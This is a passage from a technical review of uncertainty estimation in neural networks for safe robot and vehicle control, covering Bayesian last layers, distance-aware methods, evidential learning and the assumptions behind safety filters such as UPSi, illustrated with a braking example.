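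Kristiadi and colleagues tested two-class networks on noise images scaled up by a factor of 100. Ordinary networks averaged 98.8% to 100% confidence, and a Bayesian last layer lowered this to between 50.6% and 67.5%, where 50% is ideal. The theorem doesn't cover more than two classes. In a ten-class test on handwritten digits, the last-layer method was still 99.9% confident on noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000, while using a normal distribution over the weights of all layers gave 55.6%. The last-layer method did very well on the other three image collections. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the prior partly to produce low confidence on ordinary noise images, which gave the Bayesian networks an advantage on this kind of test.

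Putting uncertainty on the last layer's weights helps little in regression. If the braking model has one feature, x, with a weight of 2.05 ± 0.05, it predicts 20.5 ± 0.5 at x = 10, the same as the ensemble. The ensemble's standard deviation already grew in proportion to distance, but it was still too small.

A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), makes the variance grow faster by adding a GP equivalent to infinitely many ReLU features, spread outwards from the data. For a one-dimensional input x, the GP's variance is s²x³/3, where the user sets the scale s². In classification, z now tends to 0 and the confidence tends to an even split between the classes. Engineers can add the GP to a trained network without changing the predicted mean.

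This would eventually help a dynamics model too. If the true function has a finite Lipschitz constant, the error of a straight-line prediction grows at most in proportion to x, while the new standard deviation grows like x to the power 1.5 and must overtake it. But this may happen only far from the data. In the braking example, the interval of two standard deviations misses the truth at every x from about 0.33 to about 312 if s² = 0.01, but contains it everywhere if s² = 1. The engineer can't tell from data near zero which value to use, so the choice is another assumption about how the function behaves where nobody has measured it.

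### When unfamiliar inputs get familiar features

A second family of methods measures how far an input is from the training data and reports that distance as uncertainty. For images, distance between raw pixel values is a poor measure because shifting a picture by one pixel changes most of the values, so these methods measure distance between features.

This introduces a failure in which the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith et al., 2020) calls it *feature collapse*. Suppose the brakes were between 80 and 120 °C in every training stop, and temperature made no difference within that range. Features that depend on temperature then don't reduce the training loss, so the network may ignore temperature. If it does, a stop with brakes at 500 °C, hot enough to lose much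 of their force, gets the same features as a stop at 100 °C. Any later layer that computes uncertainty from those features, even an exact GP, gives both stops the same uncertainty.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that a network is sometimes right to ignore an input, such as the surface temperature of a distant planet. The network can't distinguish that input from brake temperature using the training data alone if neither has affected the outcome so far.

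Their method, *deterministic uncertainty quantification* (DUQ), learns a centre e_c in feature space for each class c and computes

K_c = exp(−‖W_c φ(x) − e_c‖² / (2nℓ²)),

where W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of coordinates of the centre and ℓ is a length scale. K_c is near 1 close to the centre and near 0 far away. The largest K_c determines the predicted class, and the uncertainty is the distance to that class's centre. An input far from all the centres counts as unfamiliar.

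To prevent feature collapse, training penalises the network when the gradient of the sum of all the K_c with respect to the input has a length other than 1. In a two-dimensional test, penalising only lengths above 1 was not enough, because that permits a constant function, which does not respond to changes in the input. The penalty acts only along the gradient's direction, so the features can still collapse in directions at right angles to it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative.

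The penalty also makes DUQ hard to train at scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ reached a reasonable quality on larger image collections only after the penalty was replaced with the technique that the next method uses.

### Keeping distances through the network

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents SNGP, a method that makes two changes to a neural network. It replaces the output layer with an approximate GP on the features, so the output layer's standard deviation rises towards the prior as the features move away from those of the training data. It also constrains the hidden layers to roughly preserve distance, so that inputs far from the training data have features far from those of the training data.

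To keep different inputs apart in feature space, Liu and colleagues use *residual* blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α < 1, the correction can't cancel the difference between two inputs. After m blocks, the distance between the features is at least (1 − α)ᵐ and at most (1 + α)ᵐ times the distance between the inputs. *Spectral normalisation* enforces the limit on g by shrinking a weight matrix during training whenever it can stretch a vector by more than a chosen factor.

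The lower limit rules out complete collapse but can be extremely weak. With 12 blocks and α = 0.5, two inputs a distance of 1 apart may have features only 0.00024 apart. With α = 0.9, this minimum distance falls to a trillionth. With α = 0.1, it is 0.28, but each block can barely change its input, so the network can represent only mild functions.

Liu and colleagues also approximate the GP layer, replacing the exact GP with 1,024 random cosine functions and learning a weight for each. Once the data determine all 1,024 weights, the standard deviation is small everywhere, even far from the data, which never happens with an exact GP.

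They trained on photographs of ten kinds of object and tested whether each method's uncertainty could separate these from house numbers and from photographs of other objects. The scores in the second and third columns are areas under a precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | House numbers | Other objects | Accuracy, corrupted images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 72.9% | 3.9 ms |
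| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 77.9% | 38.1 ms |
| DUQ | 0.973 | 0.854 | 71.6% | 8.7 ms |
| GP output layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 71.7% | 5.6 ms |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 74.6% | 6.3 ms |

SNGP was the best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs and about six times faster than the ensemble, though the ensemble was more accurate on corrupted images. Using spectral normalisation with the GP layer raised both detection scores by less than 0.02 over the GP layer alone, so in this test either feature collapse was mild or spectral normalisation only partly prevented it.

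These are all classification results, and recognising a house number as unfamiliar is much easier than bounding the error of a predicted speed. The closest test to driving is in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), where the task was to label every pixel in simulated street scenes with controlled changes in conditions. Ensembles and dropout were better calibrated than most of the distance-based methods. Stronger feature regularisation clearly improved calibration for only one method. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also warns that these methods are sensitive to architecture and training choices.

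### From distance to error

Even a perfect measure of distance from the training data bounds the network's error only if there is a limit on how fast that error can grow. In Knuth and colleagues' bound, the limit is the Lipschitz constant L. If the true function has Lipschitz constant L_f and the network has L_g, then L is at most L_f + L_g.

*Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (2024) derives extrapolation bounds of this general kind, in which the error grows with distance at a rate that depends on the regularity of both functions. It proves that a suitable ReLU network exists but does not show that training will produce it.

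In the braking example, L_f is 2 and the mean prediction has a slope of 2.05. If the data end at x = 0.3 and the fit there is nearly perfect, the error at x = 10 is at most about 4.05 × 9.7 ≈ 39. This bound is about twice the actual error of 18.5 and useless for planning, but it is correct, and it depends on L_f being valid rather than on disagreement between networks.

This bound uses the distance between inputs, whereas DUQ and SNGP measure the distance between features. Dividing the feature distance by the network's lower limit (1 − α)ᵐ gives the largest possible input distance. With 12 blocks and α = 0.5, this multiplies the feature distance by 4,096, so an input whose features lie only 0.01 from those of a training stop could have an error of up to 166 m/s. If the network has no lower limit, the feature distance can be zero however large the error is.

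## Can a network be trained to report its own epistemic uncertainty?

Ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks, and methods such as DUQ and SNGP estimate it from the distance to the training data. *Evidential deep learning* trains a single network to output the uncertainty directly, along with its prediction.

Evidential networks are attractive for control because they are fast, needing only one pass per prediction. A planner that compares 1,000 braking actions over 16 steps needs 16,000 predictions per decision, and an ensemble of five networks raises this to 80,000. A race car controlled 60 times a second has about 17 milliseconds to compute them all.

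### Evidence for classes

In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018), the network outputs a *Dirichlet distribution* instead of the single probability per class that an ordinary classifier outputs. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities. For each of K classes, the network produces a number e_k ≥ 0, called the evidence for that class. If α_k = e_k + 1 and S is the sum of all the α_k, then the predicted probability of class k is α_k/S and the uncertainty is u = K/S.

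Suppose the two classes are "the wheels lock" and "the wheels don't lock". With no evidence, both α values are 1, the probability of locking is 50% and u = 1. With α = (2, 8), the probability is 20% and u = 0.2. With α = (20, 80), the probability is still 20%, but u = 0.02. A controller could rely on the 20% estimate when u = 0.02 and run more tests first when u = 0.2.

The difficulty is to train the network to output the right S. Sensoy and colleagues use the squared error, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. For an outcome with y_k = 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others, this is

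Σ_k [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)], with p_k = α_k/S.

For fixed probabilities, the loss always falls as S grows, so predicting more evidence always reduces it. Sensoy and colleagues therefore add a penalty that measures how far the evidence for the classes that did not occur is from no evidence. The penalty's weight rises to 1 over the first ten passes through the data.

The loss adds up one term per stop, so the location of its minimum at a given spot depends only on the share of stops that locked the wheels, not on their number. The minimum is therefore in the same place whether two of ten stops locked or 2,000 of 10,000 did. Without the penalty, it is at infinite S. With the full penalty, it is at about α = (1, 2.86), which gives a 26% probability of locking and u = 0.52, so a thousand times more data would not change the stated uncertainty.

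Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives α = (3, 9) and u = 0.17 after ten stops, and u = 0.0002 after 10,000 stops. It counts the prior once for the whole data set, so the data eventually outweigh it. The evidential loss adds the penalty once for every stop, so the penalty grows as fast as the data.

### Evidence for a predicted speed

A dynamics model predicts numbers, not classes. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, let the network output four numbers γ, ν, α and β for each input. These define a *normal-inverse-gamma distribution*, which is a distribution over the mean μ and the noise variance σ² of the quantity to predict. (This β is a parameter of the distribution, not the confidence multiplier β of the GP bounds.) The outputs are

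prediction = γ

aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1)

epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1)).

One can interpret ν as the number of imaginary measurements behind the prediction. The epistemic variance is then the noise variance divided by ν, just as the average of ν measurements has 1/ν the variance of a single measurement.

Training compares these outputs with a measured value y. Averaging over all values of μ and σ² gives a *Student-t distribution*, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. It is centred on γ, has 2α degrees of freedom and has the squared scale

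β(1 + ν)/(να).

The main part of the loss is the negative logarithm of this distribution's density at y. The numbers ν and β affect it only through the squared scale, and many pairs of ν and β give the same squared scale. With α = 2, for example:

| ν | β | Squared scale | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | 2ν + α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 10 |
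| 99 | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 200 |

Any given measurement has the same likelihood under every row, so no amount of data can distinguish the rows. The total variance is 2 in each, but the epistemic share ranges from one half to one hundredth.

What separates the rows is the penalty that Amini and colleagues add to the loss,

λ|y − γ|(2ν + α),

where λ is a weight that the engineer sets. It is meant to reduce the claimed evidence where the prediction is wrong. At the same error, it is 2.5 times as large for ν = 4 as for ν = 1, and lowering ν always lowers it further. If α and the squared scale stay fixed, then for any λ above zero the lowest loss is at ν = 0, where the epistemic variance is the whole 2. This follows from the formulas for a thousand measurements or a million. In a real training run, ν usually won't get that far, so the reported value also depends on when training stops.

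Amini and colleagues list tuning λ as one of the main limitations of their method. On nine standard data sets, the method had the best likelihood or tied for it, and took about 1 ms per prediction, against 3 to 4 ms for dropout and ensembles with five samples each. But the likelihood is the same in all three rows of the table, so this comparison doesn't test the split. In a more relevant experiment, a network trained to estimate depth on more than 27,000 images of indoor scenes gave clearly higher uncertainty on outdoor driving scenes, about as reliably as the other methods.

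### Why no loss on single outcomes can work

Other losses have the same problem. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, studied losses that average an ordinary loss over the predicted distribution, as the squared error of Sensoy and colleagues does. For the usual convex losses, predicting the average probability with full certainty is never worse than spreading the prediction out. For repeated stops at one spot, the network's best output is therefore complete certainty about the probability that the wheels lock, at any sample size. For a concave loss, the best output is certainty that the wheels always lock, or that they never do, even if both outcomes are in the data.

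They trace the problem to missing training examples. To learn a probability, a network needs outcomes drawn from it. To learn a distribution over probabilities the same way, it would need probabilities drawn from that distribution. These don't exist, because the true probability of locking at a given spot is one fixed number. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty seems to be necessarily Bayesian and to require a prior that influences the result.

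This left open whether someone might find a better loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that nobody will. Ordinary probabilities have *proper scoring rules*, such as squared error, for which the honest forecast has the lowest expected loss. If the wheels lock with probability 0.2, the expected squared error of a forecast q is 0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8q², which is lowest at q = 0.2. They find no meaningful loss that does the same when the forecast is a whole distribution Q over probabilities, whether the network predicts classes or numbers.

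The definition they use shows why. If a forecaster believes Q and reports Q̂, the expected loss is the average of L(Q̂, Y) when a probability p is drawn from Q and an outcome Y is then drawn from p. Suppose one engineer is sure that the wheels lock half the time at a particular spot. Another thinks the spot is equally likely to be icy, so that the wheels always lock, or dry, so that they never do. The first has no epistemic uncertainty about the probability of locking and the second has as much as possible, but both expect the wheels to lock at the next stop with probability 0.5. Any report therefore has the same expected loss for both engineers, so the same reports are best for both, and no loss can make honesty the unique best choice for each of them.

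The result is about what the loss rewards, so it doesn't show that every trained network gives a bad estimate. The network's architecture, the penalty or the training procedure could still produce a useful one, but then the engineer has to justify those choices, as with a prior.

### Comparing the output with retrained networks

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *reference distribution* for testing the output of evidential networks. It is the distribution of predictions at one input that engineers would get if they collected the whole training data set many times and trained an ordinary network on each version. A bootstrapped ensemble imitates this procedure with a single data set.

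Jürgens and colleagues don't regard the reference as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the network's size, the loss and the optimiser. It also misses errors that every retrained network shares, such as errors on the icy stretch that simple networks can't represent. An evidential network that matched the reference perfectly would still give no bound on the error there.

They prove that the likelihood loss leaves the evidence undetermined for both the Dirichlet and the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, as in the table above, and that the averaged loss has a solution with complete certainty. For a common kind of penalty, which pulls the output towards a fixed distribution, they show that its weight λ in effect sets the total epistemic uncertainty over all the training inputs. They call this an "uncertainty budget". Their theorem about it is fairly weak, because they prove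 only that for any source of data, some weight gives the wrong answer at some input. This doesn't rule out a weight that works, but an engineer would need the reference distribution to find it, and anyone who can compute that distribution doesn't need the evidential network.

The experiments use problems small enough that the reference can be computed. In one, the training inputs x lie between 0 and 0.5, and the outcome is 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). Jürgens and colleagues drew 100 data sets for the reference and trained evidential networks with 100, 500 and 1,000 measurements. With the averaged loss and no penalty, the stated 95% band shrank to almost zero width around the prediction. With a penalty of weight 0.01, the band was wider but still far from the reference, especially for x above 0.5, where there were no data. Six weights from 0 to 0.5 gave similarly poor matches.

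They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 measurements, with different random starting weights. With the averaged loss and no penalty, the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With the likelihood loss, the evidence varied widely from one network to another. The penalty made the results much more consistent, though not necessarily correct.

The regression experiment used the curve y = x³ with added noise, on which Amini and colleagues had first demonstrated their method. The evidential networks predicted the mean well but the epistemic uncertainty poorly. Jürgens and colleagues used a different penalty from Amini and colleagues, so this isn't an exact test of the original method. Still, one-dimensional problems with up to 1,000 measurements should be easier than a robot's dynamics.

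### Ranking unfamiliar situations

Evidential networks nevertheless detect unfamiliar inputs well. Jürgens and colleagues explain that detection only requires unfamiliar inputs to get higher uncertainty estimates than familiar ones, so the ranking would be the same even if every epistemic variance were a hundred times too small. They suggest that the estimates may reflect how densely the training data cover a region of the network's internal features, but call for more research. If they are right, the method is also vulnerable to feature collapse.

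A controller that switches to a backup when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold needs only a ranking, because the engineer can set the threshold by trial, but computing a reachable set requires an error in metres or metres per second.

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use an evidential network in this way on a real robot arm that learns to plug in a USB connector. The network is a *safety critic*, which predicts the risk that an action will later lead to a violation, such as excessive contact force or entering a forbidden part of the motherboard, rather than the next state. It uses the four outputs and the penalty of Amini and colleagues. If either the risk or the epistemic variance exceeds its threshold, a recovery policy trained on 200 human demonstrations takes over. Shithil and Liu set the thresholds from 50 successful and 50 failed runs.

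Each method trained on the robot for three sessions of three hours. With both triggers, the robot averaged 15 unsafe events per session, and the final policy succeeded in 83% of attempts. With the risk trigger alone, it averaged 32 unsafe events per session, and the success rate was 66%. An earlier recovery method with an ordinary critic had 35 unsafe events per session and a 68% success rate. Even with both triggers, the robot averaged five unsafe events an hour, and Shithil and Liu claim no formal guarantee.

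They also tested how well each critic recognised unsafe runs in the familiar setting and after they added new objects and rearranged cables. The calibration error is the average gap between a critic's confidence and its accuracy.

| Critic | Unsafe runs detected, familiar | Unsafe runs detected, changed | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, changed | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
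| Dropout, 10 passes | 67% | 40% | 0.29 | 0.13 | 4.2 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 82% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.30 | 8.2 ms |
| SEVI | 82% | 57% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 2.6 ms |

SEVI was the best calibrated and the fastest, but in the changed setting it missed 43% of the unsafe runs. The calibration error measures average calibration on one task and doesn't test whether the epistemic variance is the right size. The speed mattered little because the robot had 100 ms to choose each action. Shithil and Liu didn't try an ensemble as the trigger on the robot, so the drop in unsafe events doesn't show that evidential uncertainty is better than ensemble disagreement.

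In the changed setting, the critic with only the risk trigger wrongly flagged 36% of the safe runs, while the one with both triggers wrongly flagged 9%. This is puzzling because, if the risk threshold is the same, a second trigger can only add alarms. Something else must have differed between the two versions, perhaps the threshold, and it may account for part of the improvement on the robot.

Shithil and Liu also tested whether the epistemic variance falls as data accumulate. They recorded 200 runs in which the connector got stuck in the same narrow place, and trained critics on 20, 100 or all 200 of them, three times each. On 50 further runs from that place, the variance was highest with 20 training runs and lowest with 200. Epistemic variance should fall with more data, but this could happen even if the split between epistemic and aleatoric variance were arbitrary. More data improve the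 fit and so reduce the total variance, and any fixed share of the total falls with it. Checking the split requires knowing how the aleatoric variance changed, but Shithil and Liu report only the epistemic part.

### Two outcomes from the same state

The impossibility argument relies on the loss scoring one outcome at a time. The two engineers both expected the wheels to lock half the time, but they would disagree about two stops in a row at that spot. The engineer who is certain of a 50% chance gives a probability of 0.25 that the wheels lock on both stops. The one who thinks the spot is either icy or dry gives a probability of 0.5. Johnson and colleagues (2024) use this difference by training a model to predict pairs of outcomes for the same input.

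Take all the inputs for which the network predicts the same probability of locking, and let p be the true probability at each of them. If the two outcomes at an input are independent given that input, then

P(both lock) − P(lock)² = average of p² − (average of p)² = variance of p.

For a predicted number such as the loss of speed, the covariance of the two outcomes similarly equals the variance of the true mean among those inputs. Because both outcomes can be observed, a proper scoring rule can train the network to predict their joint distribution accurately, and the epistemic variance follows by subtraction.

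Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) extend this idea with *higher-order calibration*, which requires that, among inputs with the same prediction, the predicted distribution of p match the actual distribution of the true probabilities. Two outcomes per input determine the mean and variance of that distribution, and k outcomes determine the averages of p, p², …, pᵏ.

Pairs would correct the mislabelling on the icy road, where simple networks treated the variance caused by the ice as noise. Two stops at the same spot are either both on ice or both on dry road. With 1% of the stops on ice and a deceleration 7 m/s² lower there, the covariance between the two decelerations is 0.01 × 0.99 × 7² ≈ 0.49. This equals the variance caused by the ice, so the network would classify all of that variance as epistemic. The controller would then have a signal that there is something to learn about the road. But the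 total variance would be no larger than before, so the interval would still not contain the true deceleration on ice. Like ordinary calibration, the guarantee holds only on average over the inputs that supplied the pairs, and it doesn't cover states without pairs.

### Can a physical state be repeated?

Engineers can restore a simulator's exact state and rerun the next step, but the resulting pairs describe the simulator rather than the real system. A real car never returns to exactly the same speed, position and brake temperature. If the second stop starts from a slightly different state, the two outcomes agree less than they should, and the method counts some missing knowledge as randomness. A driver can nearly reproduce a state with two coordinates, but HalfCheetah's states and actions have 23, and at that size a log of ordinary operation will hardly ever contain two similar cases. The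 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues describes the usual solution, which is to assume that outcomes at nearby inputs are representative. This is again a regularity assumption.

The engineer also has to decide what counts as the same state. Two stops made a minute apart on a wet road share the wetness, so the pair method treats its effect as missing knowledge, which a moisture sensor could supply. Two stops on different days may differ in wetness, and the method then treats the effect as randomness. If the controller could measure wetness, it needs pairs of stops made under the same wetness.

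Repetition is easier where engineers can reset the system, which the method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues already requires. If the dynamics are deterministic and only the readings are noisy, two independent sensors can supply a pair from a single run. However, a gust of wind would affect both readings, so its effect would be wrongly counted as epistemic uncertainty. Engineers can't collect pairs for dangerous states on the real machine, because nobody will repeat a stop that ends with the machine hitting a wall.

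## What is proved when neural networks replace Gaussian processes in a safety filter?

None of the neural uncertainty estimates described so far has a theorem that bounds the true error. Engineers still build safety filters on neural networks, and several papers prove results about these filters. The proofs assume something about the network that, for a GP, would be a theorem.

### One inequality, assumed or proved

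Berkenkamp and colleagues assume the uniform error bound and call a model that satisfies it "well-calibrated". Their safety proof needs only this bound and the Lipschitz constants. They assume a GP only to prove that the algorithm explores enough, because for other models it is often unclear whether the uncertainty shrinks quickly enough as data come in.

An engineer who uses a GP can replace the inequality with conditions on the kernel, the norm and the noise, which are hard to verify but are statements about the car. An engineer who uses an ensemble has no such replacement. The GP's proof works because the mean is an explicit weighted sum of the measurements and σ limits the error of that sum. A network's prediction comes from a long training run that starts from random weights, and no known theorem relates its error to the disagreement between several such networks.

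For many ensembles the inequality is false. Suppose two networks predict how much speed full braking removes in half a second. At 5 m/s they predict 3.9 and 4.1 m/s, and at 25 m/s they predict 4.2 and 4.0 m/s. Their predictions change continuously with speed, so at some speed in between they are equal and σ is zero. The error there would have to be at most β × 0, so no β is large enough unless the shared prediction is exactly right. A GP fitted to noisy data avoids this problem because its σ never reaches zero. Engineers can add a constant to the ensemble's σ, but where the networks agree, that constant has to cover the whole error, and the ensemble provides no information for choosing it.

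### A proof for GPs and experiments with ensembles

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, use the same assumption for a different purpose. Their algorithm, H-UCRL, explores by being optimistic. At each step the planner may shift the predicted next state by up to βσ in whichever direction promises more reward, as if it had extra controls. The theorem limits the total reward lost over T episodes of N steps to a constant times

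(L_σ β)ᴺ √(T N³ I_T),

where L_σ is the Lipschitz constant of σ and I_T is the largest total of squared uncertainties that the model could report on the data from T episodes. The average loss per episode shrinks to zero only if I_T grows more slowly than T. Curi and colleagues prove this for GPs and say that it is impossible to prove for general models. Even for GPs the limit is very loose. With L_σ = 1, the β of 5.72 from the earlier example and 16 steps, the first factor is about 10¹².

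In the experiments, H-UCRL swung up a pendulum with either GPs or ensembles as the dynamics model. The harder tasks, a robot arm and HalfCheetah, used ensembles of five networks. H-UCRL learned HalfCheetah faster than the competing methods, and it was the only one that swung up the pendulum when control effort was heavily penalized. These results are good for the algorithm, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the ensemble runs.

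Curi and colleagues assume a uniform error bound. They acknowledge that neural networks "are not calibrated in general", but add that engineers can recalibrate them to satisfy the assumption. This is too optimistic, because recalibration achieves only average calibration. The gap is easy to miss because "calibrated" is used for both properties.

If the assumption fails in H-UCRL, the agent loses reward. If it fails in a safety filter, the system may crash.

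### UPSi

UPSi, a filter by Frauenknecht and colleagues, is meant to provide a proper safety proof for an ensemble. A learning policy proposes an action, and the filter looks for a plan of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. As in the scheme of Koller and colleagues, the reachable sets must meet the constraints and end in a safe region, called the terminal set, where a known controller can take over. UPSi also requires the plan to stay inside the *certain set*, the set of state-action pairs where the ensemble's gain, averaged over the state coordinates, is at least a threshold ξ.

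The reachable sets are ellipsoids around the predicted trajectory. Their size depends on the aleatoric variance and on a bound on the error from linearising the dynamics. The networks' disagreement determines only whether the filter may use the model in a given place, and doesn't widen the sets.

Suppose that the true noise is σ(x) times a random number that never exceeds c in size. For one state coordinate and no feedback, the half-width of the reachable set then grows from one step to the next as

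rₙ₊₁ = √(F²rₙ² + c²σ²) + ℓrₙ²/2 + ℓ_σ c rₙ.

F is the slope of the predicted dynamics, σ is the ensemble's estimate of the noise, ℓ limits how fast the slope of the true dynamics changes, and ℓ_σ limits how fast the noise changes with the state. The last two terms are the linearisation error. With F = 1, rₙ = 0.2, c = 2, σ = 0.1, ℓ = 0.5 and ℓ_σ = 0.05, the new half-width is 0.283 + 0.01 + 0.02 ≈ 0.31.

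According to the theorem, these sets contain every state that the real system can reach. The theorem has no failure probability δ, because everything uncertain has moved into the assumptions:

- Inside the certain set, the ensemble's mean prediction equals the true mean, and no network understates the noise.
- The dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how fast their slope, the noise and the gain can change.

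A second theorem says that a filter that has found a plan once will always find one again, so the system stays within its constraints forever. It needs more:

- A known controller keeps the system in a starting region, and the data it collects make the model certain there.
- With more data, the noise estimates only improve and the certain set only grows.
- The terminal controller keeps whole reachable sets, not only single states, inside the terminal set.
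- Reachable sets computed at the next step are never wider than those computed now.

The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that the model has no bias. A threshold of ξ = 0.9 allows the standard deviation of the networks' disagreement to be up to a third of the noise's. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s and the model is always wrong by a third of that in the same direction, the bias adds up to 0.53 m/s after 16 steps. This is more than the 0.4 m/s standard deviation of the accumulated noise, and the filter makes no allowance for the bias.

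Averaging the gain over coordinates weakens the test further. A drone in the experiments has 12 state coordinates and a threshold of 0.9. If the networks agree perfectly on 11 coordinates but disagree so much on the twelfth that its gain is near 0, the average gain is about 0.92 and the point counts as certain. A threshold on the smallest gain would prevent this.

### An error in the reachable sets

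The first theorem also fails as stated, even for a perfect model. The square root in the formula combines the old deviation with the new noise as if they were standard deviations of independent errors. But the theorem is stated for all noise within the limit, including noise that always pushes in the same direction.

With F = 1, no linearisation error, and gusts that change the car's speed by at most 0.2 m/s per step, the speed can be off by 0.4 m/s after two steps, but the formula gives 0.28. After 16 steps it can be off by 3.2 m/s, and the formula gives 0.8. The mistake is in the lemma for a single step, which treats the sum of two ellipsoids as an ellipsoid whose matrix is the sum of the two matrices. That ellipsoid is too small. The paper uses a correct formula for sums when it adds the linearisation error, and applying the same formula to the noise would repair the proof. In one coordinate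 the half-widths would then add. But the repair would make the set four times as wide after 16 steps in this example.

If the gusts are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the uncorrected set still contains the speed after 16 steps in about 95% of runs. The formula therefore gives a reasonable probabilistic estimate for independent noise, which is a weaker result than the stated theorem.

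Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated pole on a cart. They trained an ensemble on 30,000 rollouts, assumed the limits were known, and simulated 100,000 trajectories from one starting state, all of which stayed inside the predicted sets. But the simulated noise was random, and random noise almost never pushes in one direction for a whole trajectory, so this test was very unlikely to expose the error.

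### The benchmarks

For the learning experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified UPSi in ways that they say break the formal guarantees. They set all the limits on rates of change to zero, left out the feedback, and required only the centre of each reachable set to lie in the certain set. They also tuned the width of the sets, which leaves a margin for a limit on a single coordinate of 1.6 predicted standard deviations on the pendulum, 3.1 on the cart and 3.2 on the drone. By the model's estimate, a pendulum plan that only just passes the check at some step has about a 6% chance of crossing that limit at that step.

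The experiments compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also plans with an ensemble but doesn't avoid uncertain regions. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum past a forbidden range of angles, to move a cart one metre to the right while keeping its pole within a permitted range of angles, and to fly a drone to a height of one metre while tilting by at most 10 degrees.

| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
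|---|---|---|---|
| State coordinates and controls | 2 + 1 | 4 + 1 | 12 + 4 |
| Training steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 11 (0.04%) | 382 (0.75%) | 430 (0.42%) |
| Training steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 142 (0.56%) | 3,660 (7.15%) | 664 (0.65%) |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Time to compute an action, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

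A step without a valid plan isn't yet a violation. Frauenknecht and colleagues plot the violations but don't state counts. They report that UPSi had consistently fewer than XMPSC, with the larger gains on the cart and the drone, and that it earned about as much reward as learning without a filter. They claim that UPSi substantially reduces violations, but not that it eliminates them.

One source of the remaining violations is the filter's fallback. When the filter finds no plan, it follows the rest of the last valid one, and when that runs out, it applies the learner's action unfiltered. The original design would switch to the terminal controller at this point. But UPSi enlarges the terminal set during training by fitting a shape around states from which it has found plans, and the controller may not work everywhere in the larger set.

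Computing one action can take ten seconds, which is too long for a drone and rules out real hardware for now, except for systems about as small as the pendulum.

Dyna-SAuR, a related method described in a 2026 overview by Frauenknecht and colleagues, has no rigorous guarantee. It trains a second policy inside the ensemble to replace each dangerous action with the nearest safe one, and it counts entering an uncertain region as a failure. Frauenknecht and colleagues report two orders of magnitude fewer failures than with methods that limit the expected cost. Both filters avoid regions where the networks disagree, and this seems to prevent many accidents whether or not there is a proof.

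### Which assumptions could a user check?

Some of UPSi's assumptions concern only the model's own calculations, so a computer can check them. It can compare the new reachable sets with the old ones at every step, and recompute the gain at a fixed list of test points after each round of training to see whether the certain set has shrunk. How fast the gain can change depends only on the networks, so engineers can in principle derive a limit from the weights.

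The assumptions about the noise and the bias concern the real system, and testing them takes repeated measurements. If a car makes 100 stops from the same state, the spread of the outcomes gives the noise's standard deviation to within about 7%, which is enough to catch a network that badly understates it. Detecting a bias of a tenth of the noise's standard deviation takes about 400 stops. These tests are feasible at a few states in a simulator or on a test rig, but the theorem needs both assumptions to hold throughout the certain set.

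A test that is easier to run compares squared errors on held-out data with the predicted variances. It combines noise and bias into one number and averages over all the data, so the ensemble on the icy road would pass despite its large error on the ice.

No measurement can show that the bias is exactly zero, so it would be more realistic to assume that the bias is at most some number b inside the certain set. Engineers could then add b to the linearisation error at each step, which the formula already allows. But a b that holds throughout the certain set is again a uniform error bound, and engineers need a way to obtain it. Knuth and colleagues get theirs from a Lipschitz constant of the network's error. The limit ℓ on the slope of the true dynamics raises the same difficulty as a Lipschitz constant, and a robot that makes contact with its surroundings violates it.

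### Certifying a Bayesian neural network

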